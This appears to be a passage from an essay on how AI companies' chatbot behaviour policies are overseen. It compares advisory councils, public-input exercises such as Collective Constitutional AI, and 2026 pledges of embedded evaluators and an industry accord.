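Advisory councils have much less power. In October 2025 OpenAI created a council of eight experts on wellbeing and AI, and said that the company remained responsible for its own decisions. Such a council can improve a policy if the company listens, but the company can also dissolve it quickly. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees objected to one of its members. Meta agreed to take Robby Starbuck's advice on political bias as part of settling his defamation suit. This is a similar arrangement, with a single adviser who was not chosen through a selection process.

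Public-input exercises address a different weakness, which is that a small number of employees write the policies. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and voted on one another's. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own, and trained a model on it. This model did as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, showed less social bias, and had similar political leanings.

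One of the public's principles asked for balanced information that reflects all sides, and the woman in Ohio could fairly cite it. But the method kept statements that won support across groups and dropped those that divided them. It would produce agreement that an answer about abortion should be balanced, but little agreement on what a balanced answer contains. Anthropic was also free to use as much of the result as it liked. In 2024 it took one principle, on respect for disability rights, into the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world for their views, and it too chose which of the resulting changes to make to its Model Spec. An independent reviewer could enforce a policy that came from this kind of exercise, so the public would help write the rule without having to judge every case.

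The most recent promises would bring outside reviewers into AI companies. In his September 12, 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who come from independent organisations and work inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on October 4 he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

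Those were pledges and an appointment, and their value will depend on whether the companies name their evaluators, publish the terms and let the evaluators report findings the companies dislike. An embedded evaluator could see what Meta's board can't, including the ratings used in training and the results of tests on unreleased models. It could also test each new version before its release. But Amodei's essay was about the pace and dangers of advanced AI, and developers have mostly asked outside testers to look for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Evaluators with that brief would have no reason to read answers about abortion unless the terms also covered the developer's behaviour policy.
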